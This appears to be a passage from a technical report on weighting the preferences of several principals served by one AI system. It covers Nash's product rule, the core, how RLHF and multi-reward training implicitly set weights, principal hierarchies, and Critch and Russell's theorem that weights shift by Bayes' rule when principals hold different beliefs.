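If nine of ten users want an AI to work on software and the tenth wants it to work on biology, the product rule gives software 90% of the hours and biology 10%. Maximising the sum would give software everything, and maximising the lowest utility would give each subject half. The product rule also avoids splitting a budget when a shared project would be better for everyone. In an example from Fain and colleagues, half of the voters value one project at 0.6, the other half value a different project at 0.6, and everyone values a third project at 0.4. If each half spent its share of the budget on its favourite, everyone would get 0.3. The product rule puts the whole budget into the third project, and everyone gets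 0.4.

In both cases, each member's weight is the inverse of their utility, as in Nash's formula. The lone biologist has nine times the weight of each software user. The frontier is straight in that example, so every split on it has the same weighted sum, and we need the product of utilities to select 90% and 10%.

The condition that utility is proportional to resources matters. If Alice and Bob each had a right to half the machine's hours, maximizing the product of their utilities would still give Alice only a third, because her utility is the square root of her hours. She would do better by taking her half. Scoring each of them by their hours instead gives each half the year, as when Alice had twice Bob's bargaining power. The ordinary core depends only on how each person ranks the available outcomes, so this rescaling doesn't change which outcomes are stable.

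In Roth's example, whether a group gains by leaving depends on how much control over the decision it takes with it. The product of the three utilities is highest at 1/3 each, which is outside the ordinary core because principals 1 and 2 could leave and get 1/2 each. But if they controlled only two thirds of the decision, they could secure their preferred arrangement only two thirds of the time, so each would have an expected utility of 1/3, the same as by staying. A consortium agreement that limits a departing group to its share of the machine could therefore stabilize an outcome that the group would otherwise abandon, as long as the group has no better project elsewhere.

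This version of the core also has a market interpretation. Unlike a chip, an AI's general behaviour affects all its users at once, which makes it a shared good like a public library. In a *Lindahl equilibrium*, people have equal budgets but face personal prices for shared goods, and at those prices they would all choose the same bundle. Fain and colleagues show that such an equilibrium is always in the core, and that the product rule finds it when utilities satisfy the condition above. The prices are only used in the calculation, so nobody has to pay them.

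Protecting groups in this way may reduce total utility only slightly. Fain and colleagues calculated core outcomes from real votes on city budgets and found that they matched the outcomes with the highest total utility. However, the votes recorded only which projects each resident approved, and the principals of a shared AI may be more sharply divided than a city's residents.

A harder problem is that principals can gain by misreporting what they want. Suppose nine members care only about one project, and the tenth values it at 1/3 and a second project at 2/3. If everyone is honest, the product rule puts all the hours into the first project, and the tenth member gets 0.333. If the tenth member claims to care only about the second project, that project gets 10% of the hours, and the member gets 0.367 by their true values.

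No rule avoids this problem without some other drawback. Aziz and colleagues cite a proof that, even when members only like or dislike each option, no rule can combine efficiency, immunity to false reports and a guarantee that each of n members has at least a 1/n chance of an outcome they like. Under their alternative, each member controls 1/n of the time and divides it among whichever of their liked options have the most support from others. Nobody can gain by lying under that rule, and like-minded groups get their proportional share, but the outcome can be inefficient. The product rule is efficient if the reports are true, so the choice depends on how well the principals can check one another's reports.

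## How are weights set in AI systems today?

AI developers rank the parties whose instructions count, pool many people's ratings into one score, or add up several scores using weights they choose themselves. A single language model often combines all three methods. Developers seldom derive weights from a bargain, a market or a test of stability.

### Ranking the principals

OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes how its models should behave and sorts instructions into levels of authority. OpenAI's rules come first, followed by the instructions of the developer who built the application, the user's requests, and finally default guidelines that developers and users can change. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. Text from a web page or a tool has no authority by default.

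Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026) names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, operators (the businesses that build products on Claude) and users. It says Claude should trust them in roughly that order, but the ranking is not strict. An operator can limit what Claude does for users but cannot make Claude work against them. For instance, whatever the operator wants, Claude should tell users what it cannot help with and should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. If several users share Claude, the operator can give one user authority over a project's design and another authority over its resources.

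A strict ranking works like Che and colleagues' maximisation in rounds, so the lower-ranked principal gets only what can be given without reducing what the higher-ranked one gets. If Alice is the operator, Bob is the user, and Alice asks for the whole year, a strict ranking gives it to her. If the developer guarantees Bob a utility of at least 0.36, she gets 64% of the hours, the same as with weights of 1.6 for her and 1 for him. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, for AI training, that maximising a weighted sum while guaranteeing everyone a minimum is the same as maximising a sum with extra weight for those who would otherwise fall below that minimum.

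Nobody chose the figure of 1.6, and it would change if the machine improved. Real hierarchies also rank instructions, not utilities, so an operator's preference for formal prose overrides a user's need for simple language, however much more the user would gain. This does let operators predict what their products will do. Both companies wrote their own rankings and put themselves at the top. Anthropic says it ranks itself first because it trains Claude and is ultimately responsible for it.

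### Pooling many people's ratings

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses and pick the better one. The developer uses all the choices together to train a reward model, which scores responses, without anyone setting an explicit weight for any rater. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that score well.

Wojtowicz and colleagues show where the weights come from. They assume that each rater's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, such as its length or tone, and that raters pick the response they prefer more reliably the more they prefer it. For a question z, let μ_z be the share of labels that favour the first response, p_z the fitted model's probability of choosing it, and α_z the difference in features between the two responses. The best fit satisfies

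average over z of (μ_z − p_z) · α_z = 0.

The rater's identity does not appear in this equation. If the model receives the same mix of questions in use as in training, its average effect on each person is the same as if it had copied a randomly chosen rater's answer to each question. A group's influence is therefore its share of the labels, and whoever recruits the raters decides that share.

These shares are not priority weights. Suppose two groups each supply half the labels and disagree about two kinds of question. Getting its way is worth 3 to the first group on the first kind and 1 on the second, and the reverse for the second group. If everyone labels according to their preference, the model sides with each group half the time on both kinds, and each group averages 2 for every pair of questions, one of each kind. Both would get 3 if each group decided the kind it cared about more. The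 pooled outcome is therefore not Pareto-optimal, so maximizing a weighted sum with positive weights could not produce it.

Inconsistent labels reduce this loss slightly, because people label less consistently when they care less about a question. In the logistic model that Wojtowicz and colleagues use, the first group would win about 61% of the questions that matter more to it. But this also gives raters a reason to exaggerate.

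Wojtowicz and colleagues compare pooled training with maximising total welfare by asking what would happen if one rater's labels on one question counted slightly more. The effect on welfare is how far the rater's choices on that question differ from the model's, multiplied by how much welfare would change if the model moved towards the response in question. After pooled training, these effects average zero across all the labels, but each would have to be zero if the label weights maximised welfare. Pooled training can therefore leave some labels counting for far too little and others for far too much, as long as the errors cancel.

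A developer who knows which rater gave each label can weight the raters differently on each question, and so produce a model whose preferences match any chosen weighted average of theirs. If the labels are anonymous and equally weighted, the developer can match at most one such average, whatever questions the raters are asked.

Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated separate preferences for each of 2,387 people who had compared language model responses. Pooled training, maximising total welfare and copying a random rater's preferred choice each left some of them worse off than choosing between responses at random. Guaranteeing everyone at least the random result removed this harm but lowered average welfare, mostly because of a few people whose preferences were hard to satisfy without lowering other people's welfare.

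All this assumes that the model reproduces the proportions it has learned. But RLHF usually trains the model to maximize reward, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, point out that without the penalty, a model choosing between two options always picks the one the majority prefers, even if that majority is just over half.

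With more than two options, the model may not pick the majority's first choice. RLHF without the penalty picks the response with the highest Borda score, which is the average number of alternatives that raters rank below it. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A scores 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and B scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4, so the model always answers B. Without C, which nobody ranks first, it would always answer A. The people who choose which responses to compare therefore also affect whose preferences prevail.

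### Adding up several reward models

Developers often want a model to be accurate, concise and safe at once, so they score each quality separately and add the scores using weights they choose. He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, call the choice of weights "often subjective". The weights apply to qualities, and people influence the result only through the ratings used to produce each score. A group that supplied many of the helpfulness ratings and few of the safety ratings gains influence when the developer gives helpfulness more weight.

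Even equal weights do not give the scores equal influence. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive what happens to a score r_m in one small training step of size η, when the weights are λ_j:

change in r_m ≈ η · Σ λ_j · Cov(r_m, r_j), summed over all scores j.

The covariance measures how much two scores rise and fall together across the model's responses. A score that hardly varies between responses has little effect on training, whatever its nominal weight. In one test, Lu and Jiang trained a small model with equal weights on following instructions, conciseness and "helpfulness", which they measured by word count up to a limit. Helpfulness had by far the weakest covariance with the total. The helpfulness score fell by 0.04, while the instruction-following score rose by 0.19.

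Lu and Jiang's results also show that training weights correspond only loosely to the weights in the theory. The equally weighted model scored 0.72 for helpfulness, 0.69 for instruction-following and 0.90 for conciseness, an average of 0.77. A model trained with weights of 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20 scored 0.99, 0.61 and 0.96, an average of 0.85. The averages are not strictly comparable, because Lu and Jiang judged conciseness against each model's own earlier responses, but the unequal weights also did better on the other two scores combined. Training with equal weights did not maximise the equally weighted sum. The weights only steered a search that stopped well short of the frontier, so they did not act as exchange rates along it, as they do in the theory.

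### Experiments with other rules

Several groups have tried rules closer to those of bargaining theory. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GTAlign*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to maximise √(U·L), where U is the user's welfare and L is the model's own. This is Nash's product with equal bargaining power and a disagreement point of zero. Answer quality makes up half of U, and brevity and speed make up the rest. L is 40% quality, 20% brevity and 40% reasoning about the conversation as a game in a set format. Zhu and colleagues fixed these percentages before training, and compared their model with one trained on an equally weighted sum.

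| Type of question | User's score, sum | User's score, product | Model's score, sum | Model's score, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.292 | 0.417 | 0.626 | 0.611 |
| Writing | 0.397 | 0.465 | 0.780 | 0.753 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.618 | 0.656 | 0.798 | 0.816 |
| Safety | 0.620 | 0.622 | 0.804 | 0.824 |

Training on the product of the scores helped the lower-scoring party, as Nash's rule should. On mathematics questions, the final scores imply a weight for the user about 1.5 times the model's. But training on the product also gave a higher sum than training on the sum did, on all four types of question, so training on the sum had not maximised it. At least part of the improvement therefore came from easier training rather than a better choice of weights.

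Three people rated answers from the GTAlign model at 4.15 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.73 for a version trained only to imitate good answers. They did not rate the model trained on the sum of the scores, so the study has no human evidence that training on the product works better. The reward also differs from Nash's rule because it multiplies the scores of each response, while Nash's rule multiplies the parties' expected utilities. If a model alternates equally between a response worth (1, 0) and one worth (0, 1), each party has an expected utility of 0.5, but every response earns a reward of zero.

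Lu and Jiang tested another form of Nash's rule, Nash-MTL, as one of nine existing ways to combine scores. Nash-MTL solves a new bargaining problem at every training step. A score's gain is how much the step would raise it, and the disagreement point is taking no step. The method picks the step with the largest product of gains, so each score's weight is the inverse of its gain, as in Nash's formula.

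On the instruction-following test, Nash-MTL reached 0.63 for helpfulness, 0.67 for instruction-following and 0.96 for conciseness. Compared with equal weights, only conciseness was better, and the helpfulness score varied about ten times as much between repeated runs.

Lu and Jiang then trained three models on mathematics problems, scoring accuracy, clarity and conciseness. They counted a run as failing if one score fell well below its peak while another improved. They tested the nine methods and one of their own in 30 runs. Nineteen failed, and accuracy was always the score that fell. All but one of the failures were on two models from the Qwen2.5 family, where accuracy under Nash-MTL dropped by at least 10 percentage points from its peak. On a newer Qwen3 model, all three scores improved under Nash-MTL, while accuracy fell by 20 points under equal weights. The choice of model thus mattered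 more than the weighting rule. Bargaining again at every step also gives little protection over a whole run, because the disagreement point moves with the model. Once a score has fallen, later bargaining starts from the lower level.

He and Maghsudi's method, PAMA, replaces subjective weights with a formula. In effect, it reinforces a response only if the response does better than expected on every score. They report better results than a fixed weighted sum when training models for qualities such as positive sentiment and length. In Lu and Jiang's mathematics tests, however, two of the three models trained with PAMA failed to learn the task, perhaps because so few responses met this condition.

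Kim and colleagues aim for proportional influence instead. Pairwise comparisons give only an upper limit on how many people rank a response first, since no more people can rank it first than prefer it to its strongest rival. Their method gives each response a probability proportional to this limit. In the example with responses A, B and C, the limits are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, so the model answers A 60% of the time and B 40%, matching the raters' first choices.

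They tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, comparing each film's chance of being recommended with the share of people who ranked it first. Standard RLHF gave some people's favourites no chance. Under the proportional rule, every film's chance was at least 49% of its share of first-place rankings, but the recommendation beat a randomly chosen film in only 60% of comparisons, down from 78%. Groups also had less to gain by misreporting their preferences under the proportional rule.

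The effect was smaller in a language model. When Kim and colleagues trained a model to suit simulated raters who preferred different writing styles, the lowest ratio was 0.50, compared with 0.38 under a standard method. For raters who wanted different levels of expertise, it was 0.14, compared with 0.13. The guarantee covers only first choices, so it may not favour a compromise that everyone would accept.

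In *federated learning*, participants train a shared model without handing over their data. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) treated countries as the participants and used 2,554 questions from international opinion surveys. For each country, a small local model scored how well the shared model's answers matched that country's opinions, and a central server combined the scores. A plain average of these scores gives every country the same weight, whatever its population.

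Srewa and colleagues' adaptive rule gives more weight to countries that the model has served badly so far. If two countries have past scores of 0.8 and 0.6, their weights are about 0.12 and 0.88. Once the scores are nearly equal, the server returns to a plain average. They compared this rule with using the average, the lowest or the highest score, and found that it gave the most even results while keeping overall alignment competitive. Its fairness index was about 0.99 out of 1 on two of their six measures of agreement. The rule resembles Nash's in favouring whoever has gained least, but it does not distinguish a neglected country from one whose opinions are simply hard to predict.

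An earlier paper by Chaudhury and colleagues, *Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability* (2022), came closer to the theory of coalitions. It applied to a shared model the kind of core that Fain and colleagues used for city budgets, and also reached it by maximising the product of utilities. In this kind of core, a group that leaves can count on only its proportional share of the utility from a model of its own. The guarantee is exact when participants' training losses are convex, but only approximate for neural networks.

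### How far practice matches the theory

None of these methods puts the principals' utilities on an agreed scale. The logistic model of ratings does supply a common unit, in which a difference of 1 means that a person picks the better response 73% of the time. Adding utilities in this unit resembles Edgeworth's rule of counting just noticeable differences equally. A rater who is unusually discerning, or merely consistent, then counts for more, like the wine expert in Argenziano and Gilboa's example.

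The parties to the supposed bargain are often not principals. Some are measures such as word count, which cannot reject a deal, and the "model's welfare" in GTAlign is largely its developers' view of good reasoning. Showing that Nash's rule balances such scores is no evidence that it would settle a dispute between two laboratories. Raters are people, but they are usually paid to judge responses and may never use the resulting model.

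Most of these methods also leave out a principal's fallback, meaning what it could get elsewhere. Nash-MTL sets the fallback at taking no training step, and GTAlign sets it at a score of zero, but neither value reflects a principal's actual alternatives. Of the methods above, only the one by Chaudhury and colleagues accounts for what a group could achieve alone. A hospital with enough data to train its own model has a real alternative, but pooled training would give it the same influence as any other source with as many labels.

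Ratings also mix beliefs with values. If Alice and Bob want the same cure but believe different compounds will work, they will prefer different answers about which to test first, and the reward model will record only that their preferences differ. If a trial later shows that Alice was wrong, the training data won't show which of her other labels depended on the same mistake. A system can respond to such evidence only if it keeps each principal's probabilities separate from their utilities.

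## What happens to the weights when principals hold different beliefs?

So far, Alice and Bob have agreed about the facts and disagreed only about what they want. If they also expect different things to happen, each judges a proposed policy by their own probabilities. Both may then prefer a policy that favours Alice if her predictions come true and Bob if his do. An AI that follows such a policy changes the principals' weights as it makes observations.

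### A bet on the colour of a cake

Critch and Russell show this with the cake from an earlier section. A robot will either halve the cake or give all of it to one person. Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it is red and Bob is 90% sure it is green. They must choose the robot's policy before anyone sees the cake.

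| Policy | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Halve it, whatever the colour | 20 | 20 |
| All to Alice if red, all to Bob if green | 27 | 27 |
| Halve it if red, all to Bob if green | 18 | 29 |
| All to Alice if red, halve it if green | 29 | 18 |
| All to Alice, whatever the colour | 30 | 0 |

Giving the whole cake to whoever was right is worth 0.9 × 30 = 27 to each of them, so both prefer it to a guaranteed half. The policy is in effect a bet, and it makes the robot's decision depend on the colour even though neither principal cares about the colour itself.

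No fixed weights produce this policy if the robot applies them after seeing the cake. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, the weighted sum is 30r for giving Alice the cake, 20 for halving it and 30(1 − r) for giving it to Bob. These values are the same whether the cake is red or green.

As before, the robot halves the cake if r is between 1/3 and 2/3, and each person's half is worth 20 to them. Outside that range, one person always gets the whole cake and the other expects 0.

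At r = 1/3, halving the cake ties with giving it all to Bob, so the robot could choose by colour, halving a red cake and giving Bob all of a green one. That policy is worth 18 to Alice and 29 to Bob. But no way of breaking this tie gives Alice more than 20, and no way of breaking the tie at r = 2/3 gives Bob more than 20. So no value of r gives both of them 27.

### From fixed weights to shifting ones

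The bet maximises a weighted sum with fixed weights if the weights multiply the utility each principal expected before the robot observed anything. Critch and Russell's theorem follows from working out what those weights imply after the robot has made observations.

1. The argument with the touching line still holds when beliefs differ. It needs only a convex feasible set, and a lottery between two policies still gives each principal the average of their two expected utilities, by that principal's own probabilities. A Pareto-optimal policy π therefore maximises w_A·E_A(π) + w_B·E_B(π) for some weights that add up to 1.
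2. Now imagine a coin that lands on "Alice" with probability w_A and on "Bob" with probability w_B. If it lands on "Alice", the world works as she believes and the AI's payoff is her utility. If it lands on "Bob", his beliefs and his utility apply. The expected payoff of a policy in this imaginary world is exactly the weighted sum in step 1, so the AI should act like a single decision-maker who cannot see how the coin landed.
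3. A single decision-maker's best plan must also be the best way to continue after any history that could occur. The AI can therefore choose each action by asking how likely each side of the coin is now, given what it has observed.
4. Bayes' rule answers that question. The probability of each side is proportional to its initial probability times the probability that this side gave to the observations.

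In symbols, after observations o and actions a, the current weight of principal j is

current w_j ∝ w_j · P_j(o | do(a)),

where "do(a)" means that the AI took those actions, and the weights are scaled to add up to 1. The AI then picks the action with the highest sum of current weights times expected utilities, with each principal's expected utility calculated from that principal's own beliefs and updated on the observations.

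Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights. If the cake turns out to be red, the weights become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Alice gets the whole cake because her weight is above two thirds. If the cake is green, the weights are reversed and Bob gets all of it.

The shift doesn't have to be symmetrical. In another of Critch and Russell's examples, which Desai and colleagues use to explain the theorem, Alice is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse will appear tomorrow, and Bob is 80% sure that they won't. Both start with a weight of 0.5. If the Horsemen appear, Alice's weight rises to 0.82, because she considered that 4.5 times as likely as Bob did. If they don't, her weight falls to 0.11, because Bob considered that eight times as likely as she did.

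The initial weights depend on the arbitrary units used to measure each principal's utility, but an observation multiplies the ratio of the weights by the same factor whatever the units.

The imaginary coin is easiest to accept when the principals want the same thing. Suppose Alice and Bob both want only a cure, Alice gives the first compound an 80% chance of passing a test, and Bob gives it 40%. If the compound passes, equal weights become 2 to 1 in Alice's favor. The AI then behaves like a researcher who thinks Alice's theory is twice as likely as Bob's. If they want different things, the same calculation also counts Alice's wishes twice as much as Bob's, though the test provided no evidence about whose wishes deserve more weight.

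Critch calls the coin a fiction that links what is true to what ought to be done. He suggests that a person who implicitly weighed several outlooks in this way might feel they were discovering the answer to a moral question, when they were only learning which outlook gave better predictions.

### Why the formula takes actions as given

Without the "do" in the formula, the AI's own behaviour could hide the disagreement. Suppose the robot has seen a red cake and given it to Alice, and must now decide who gets the plate. Under the agreed policy, the robot gives Alice the cake only if the cake is red, so anyone who treated the robot's action as ordinary evidence would be certain that the cake was red. Alice and Bob would both assign probability 1 to the observation, and the weights would become equal again.

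The formula instead uses the probability of the observation if someone had fixed the robot's actions in advance. Giving Alice the cake does not make it red, so the probabilities are still 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob.

Taking actions as given loses nothing when we compare Alice's and Bob's beliefs. The probability of a whole history is the probability of its observations, given the actions, times the probability that the policy chose those actions. Alice and Bob both know the policy, so they can disagree only about the first factor, which describes how the world responds to actions. The second factor is the same for both and cancels in the ratio of their probabilities.

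This also matters when the AI chooses which evidence to collect. If it tests the first compound, the weights should depend on how well each principal predicted the result, not on whether they expected the AI to run that test. The choice of test can still affect who gains weight, so principals have a reason to try to influence that choice, as a later section explains.

When the principals have the same beliefs, they give every observation the same probability. Each observation therefore multiplies all the weights by the same number, which cancels when the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. The AI's estimates of what will serve Alice or Bob may still change a great deal as it learns, but their weights stay where they started. This is the fixed weighted sum from the report's earlier sections. Weights also stay fixed if the principals disagree only about things the AI never observes.

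### What each principal expects to gain

Before the robot sees the cake, Alice expects her weight to rise from 0.5 to an average of 0.82, because she thinks it has a 90% chance of becoming 0.9 and a 10% chance of becoming 0.1. Bob expects the same for his own weight. They cannot both be right, because their weights must add up to 1. A bystander who thought red and green equally likely would expect no change on average.

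Each principal always expects the logarithm of their own weight to rise, unless everyone predicts the observation equally. Logarithms are convenient here because the effects of successive observations add up instead of multiplying. By Alice's probabilities, the expected change in the logarithm of the ratio of her weight to Bob's is

Σ P_A(o) · log(P_A(o) / P_B(o)), summed over all possible observations o.

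Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities match and positive otherwise. For the cake, it is about 1.76. QuantEcon's *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets*, an online economics lecture, derives the same drift for traders who disagree about future incomes. Which trader's weight grows depends on the truth, not on what either trader expects. Blume and Easley (2006) studied who survives in the long run in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, which the next section covers.

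For some principals, a higher expected log of their weight means higher expected utility. The two firms in the market section each valued computing power by its logarithm, and each firm's share of the pool equalled its weight. Suppose they start with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the large firm gives a new law a 20% chance of passing while the small firm gives it 80%. If the law passes, the large firm's share falls to 69%, and if it fails, it rises to 97%. By its own probabilities, each firm expects higher utility than its original share would give.

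This does not hold for every utility function. In the example of the shared research machine, equal weights gave Alice a utility of 0.5 and Bob 0.75. Suppose they will learn the result of a pilot study before the year begins, and Alice thinks it is 60% likely to be positive while Bob thinks it is 40% likely. Starting from equal weights, the AI would give Alice 56% of the hours after a positive result and 11% after a negative one. Alice would then expect a utility of 0.583, but Bob would expect 0.708, less than the 0.75 he had without the bet.

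Both gain if Alice accepts an initial weight of 0.9 to Bob's 1. Her share of the hours then becomes 46% or 9%, and Alice expects 0.525 while Bob expects 0.764. The theorem guarantees only that, for any Pareto-optimal deal, some initial weights produce it. Principals who replace fixed weights with shifting ones may therefore need to bargain again over the initial weights.

Weights can also shift without changing what the AI does. Suppose Alice is only 60% sure that the cake is red and Bob is 60% sure that it is green. From equal weights, a red cake raises Alice's weight to 0.6, but the robot gives someone the whole cake only if their weight is above two thirds, so it halves the cake whatever the colour. Both would prefer this, because the bet would now be worth only 0.6 × 30 = 18 to each of them, less than the 20 from an even split.

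The smaller shift can still matter later. Suppose the robot also sees the colour of the cake's box before deciding, and that Alice and Bob disagree about it in the same way and think the two colours are independent. If both colours are red, the ratio of the weights is 0.36 to 0.16, so Alice's weight is 0.69 and she gets the cake. If the colours differ, the weights are equal again and the robot halves the cake. Each principal expects 20.4 from this policy, slightly more than from always splitting.

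### A test in a small grid world

Desai and colleagues built an agent that follows the theorem and ran it in a modified version of FrozenLake, a simple simulation in which an agent moves north, south, east or west across a grid. They placed two goals on the grid, one for each principal.

Principal 1 wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed every move would work as intended. Principal 2 wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed the ice was slippery, so that a move would fail with probability 0.2 and take the agent to an unintended neighbouring square. The agent could always see where it was, but it did not know which principal's model was correct. Desai and colleagues calculated its policy in advance for a range of weights.

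In the first run, the ice was not slippery. The agent set off towards goal 2, but turned towards goal 1 at frame 9, after eight successful moves. Principal 1 had given each success a probability of 1 and Principal 2 had given it 0.8, so each success multiplied the ratio of Principal 1's weight to Principal 2's by 1.25, and all eight together multiplied it by about 6. As with the cake, the weights changed at every step, but the agent changed direction only once they had shifted far enough.

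In the second run, the ice was slippery and the first move failed. Principal 1 had given this a probability of zero, so Principal 1's weight immediately fell to zero and the agent headed for goal 2. Later successes could not have restored the weight, because any number times zero is zero. Principal 1 expected to lose nothing by agreeing to this rule, because it believed a slip was impossible.

If Principal 1 had allowed a 1% chance of failure, and had agreed with Principal 2 about where a failed move would lead, one failure would have divided the ratio by 20 instead of reducing it to zero, and about 14 successful moves would have made up the loss. Principals who agree to shifting weights therefore have good reason to avoid complete certainty about anything the AI might observe.

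The experiment shows that the calculation can run and produces the behaviour that the theorem predicts, but it used only one small grid and two simple models of movement. It also did not test AIs that can observe the world only partly, which the theorem covers. The conference reviewers of the paper by Desai and colleagues asked for more varied experiments. One objected to the name "negotiable reinforcement learning", because the agent chose actions using models that the principals had supplied instead of learning from rewards by trial and error.

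The reviewers had more serious doubts about those models. One found the idea "conceptually genius" but thought that principals might be unable or unwilling to state their beliefs precisely enough. Another pointed out that people often cannot give exact probabilities, and suggested methods that work with ranges or other imprecise beliefs. This is a difficulty for the formula because small differences between low probabilities can greatly change the weights. Bob may see little difference between giving an event a probability of 1% and 0.1%, but if the event happens, that choice makes a tenfold difference to his weight relative to Alice's.

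### Knowing the other side's beliefs and still disagreeing

The theorem's priors are whatever the principals believe when they create the AI. Critch and Russell assume that these priors differ even though they are *common knowledge*, meaning that Alice knows Bob's priors, Bob knows that she knows them, and so on.

In the cake example, suppose Bob may have looked through the bakery window. If he had seen a red cake, he would refuse the bet, so his agreement is evidence that the cake is green. If Alice thinks there is an 80% chance that he looked, then once he agrees, her probability of a red cake should fall from 90% to 64%. The bet is now worth about 19 to her, so she should insist on half the cake. An AI that used her original 90% would carry out a deal she would reject on reflection.

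The principals must therefore still disagree after exchanging views. Gollier (2003), in *Collective Risk-Taking Decisions with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, similarly assumes that investors' opinions differ because they view the world differently, not because some have better information. Two governments that have studied the same data might disagree in this way about how an economy will respond to automation.

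Critch suggests that principals with private information could trade it before fixing the AI's policy. Alice might accept a smaller initial weight if Bob shared what he knew, since better information would help her choose a policy. Alternatively, each principal could state what they would believe given each possible opinion of the other, and they could then look for a pair of opinions consistent with both statements. There may be several such pairs, and Critch leaves open how to choose among them.

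Economists have also studied groups whose members have private information. *Equilibrium Contracts for Syndicates with Differential Information* (Kobayashi, 1980) uses common knowledge to define a version of the core for such groups. Their members have to agree on what to reveal as well as how to share the results. Critch and Russell's theorem applies only after that problem has been solved, and it does not ensure that anyone reports their beliefs honestly. A later section discusses honest reporting.

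### The same result in the economics of risk-sharing

Economists had worked out much of this theory decades earlier by studying how groups share risk. Borch (1962), in *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market*, considered insurance companies that pass parts of their risks to one another. He found that if each company did the best it could at given prices, the market would not generally reach a Pareto-optimal outcome, so the companies would have to negotiate.

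Wilson (1968), in *The theory of syndicates*, took up groups that make a joint decision under uncertainty and share the payoff. Wilson explicitly allowed the members to differ in both their attitudes to risk and their probabilities, though Gollier later described the paper as covering only identical beliefs. An efficient way to share a payoff must satisfy Borch's condition in every possible state of the world s:

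w_i · p_i(s) · (marginal utility of member i in state s) is the same for every member i.

Here p_i(s) is the probability that member i gave to that state. It multiplies the initial weight w_i, as the likelihood does in Critch and Russell's formula. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1981), in *Wilson's Theory of Syndicates Revisited*, give an example with two members who have logarithmic utilities. With equal weights, each member's share of the payoff is proportional to the probability that this member gave to the state that occurred. The two firms followed the same rule but began with unequal weights.

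Wilson also asked when a group can act like one person with a single utility function and a single set of probabilities. He concluded that, if beliefs differ, it can do so exactly when each member's share in every state depends linearly on the group's total payoff. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983) later showed in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* that linear sharing is sufficient but not always necessary.

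A shared AI does not need to meet any such condition, because the imaginary coin selects beliefs and utility together as one outlook. The AI can act like one decision-maker who is unsure which outlook applies, even when no single utility function and set of probabilities could represent the group.

The economists Beker and Espino follow the weights over time in a 2007 draft of *The Dynamics of Efficient Asset Trading with Heterogeneous Beliefs*. They show that an efficient planner must keep adjusting what investors receive according to how well each investor's prior predicted events. The planner doesn't need the detailed history if it tracks the current state, the investors' initial beliefs and the ratio of the likelihoods their priors gave to past events.

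According to QuantEcon, the weights follow Bayes' rule. A trader's current weight equals the probability that an observer would now give to that trader's model if the observer had started with the initial weights as probabilities. With logarithmic utility, this weight is also the trader's share of total wealth. Traders in a complete market therefore settle their bets without a planner or an AI to change the weights.

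Beliefs also affect the initial market weights. In QuantEcon's example, one trader expects to receive half of all income on average, but the other expects the first trader to receive five sevenths. The second trader's belief raises the market value of the first trader's future income, so the first trader starts with a weight of about 0.59.

Critch and Russell extended the theory to an agent whose actions affect what happens and what it observes. In Beker and Espino's economy, events occur regardless of what the planner does, and the planner only divides a good among investors. A shared AI may have to choose which experiment to run, act without seeing the full state of the world, or make a decision that can't be divided among its principals, such as where to build a data centre. Critch and Russell's theorem covers all these cases, and each principal's utility can depend in any way on the whole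 course of events.

The AI papers also point out that when principals' beliefs differ, an AI built to maximise a fixed weighted sum of their current expected utilities can give up deals that every principal would have preferred at the start, even though this design may look like a direct application of Harsanyi's theorem. Neither Critch and Russell nor Desai and colleagues cite Borch or Wilson, and both acknowledge that the proof uses only basic facts about convexity and linear algebra.

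## Does the principal with the most accurate beliefs end up with all the weight?

The principal with the most accurate beliefs usually ends up with all the weight if the AI runs for long enough. Every observation multiplies the ratio of two principals' weights by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. A principal whose probabilities are closer to the truth gains a little on average each time, and the gains compound. Economists have studied the same process among traders for decades and have worked out how quickly it happens and when it doesn't.

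### Natural selection among traders

The idea started as a defence of economic theory. Critics doubted that managers had enough information to maximise profits. Armen Alchian in 1950 and Milton Friedman in 1953 replied that competition would favour whichever firms happened to act most like profit maximisers. In finance, Paul Cootner argued similarly in 1964 that traders who forecast better than average would grow richer, so their forecasts would increasingly influence prices. Blume and Easley (2008) trace this history in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, and use the name *market selection hypothesis* for the claim that markets move wealth towards traders with more accurate beliefs. In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley (2006) think people are mistaken when they credit the version about traders' beliefs to Friedman, as they often do.

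De Long, Shleifer and colleagues challenged the hypothesis in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (1989). They modelled *noise traders*, people who trade on mistaken beliefs or meaningless signals, and found that these traders can earn higher expected returns than rational investors. They went further in *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (1991), arguing that noise traders who misjudge risk can come to own most of the market's wealth.

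Blume and Easley reply that a high expected return does not ensure survival. For example, a repeated bet that multiplies wealth by 1.8 or 0.4 with equal probability has an average return of 10% per round, but one win and one loss leave 72% of the original wealth. Long-run growth depends on the expected logarithm of the multiplier, which is negative here. The 1991 model also takes prices as given, so nobody in it profits from the noise traders' mistakes.

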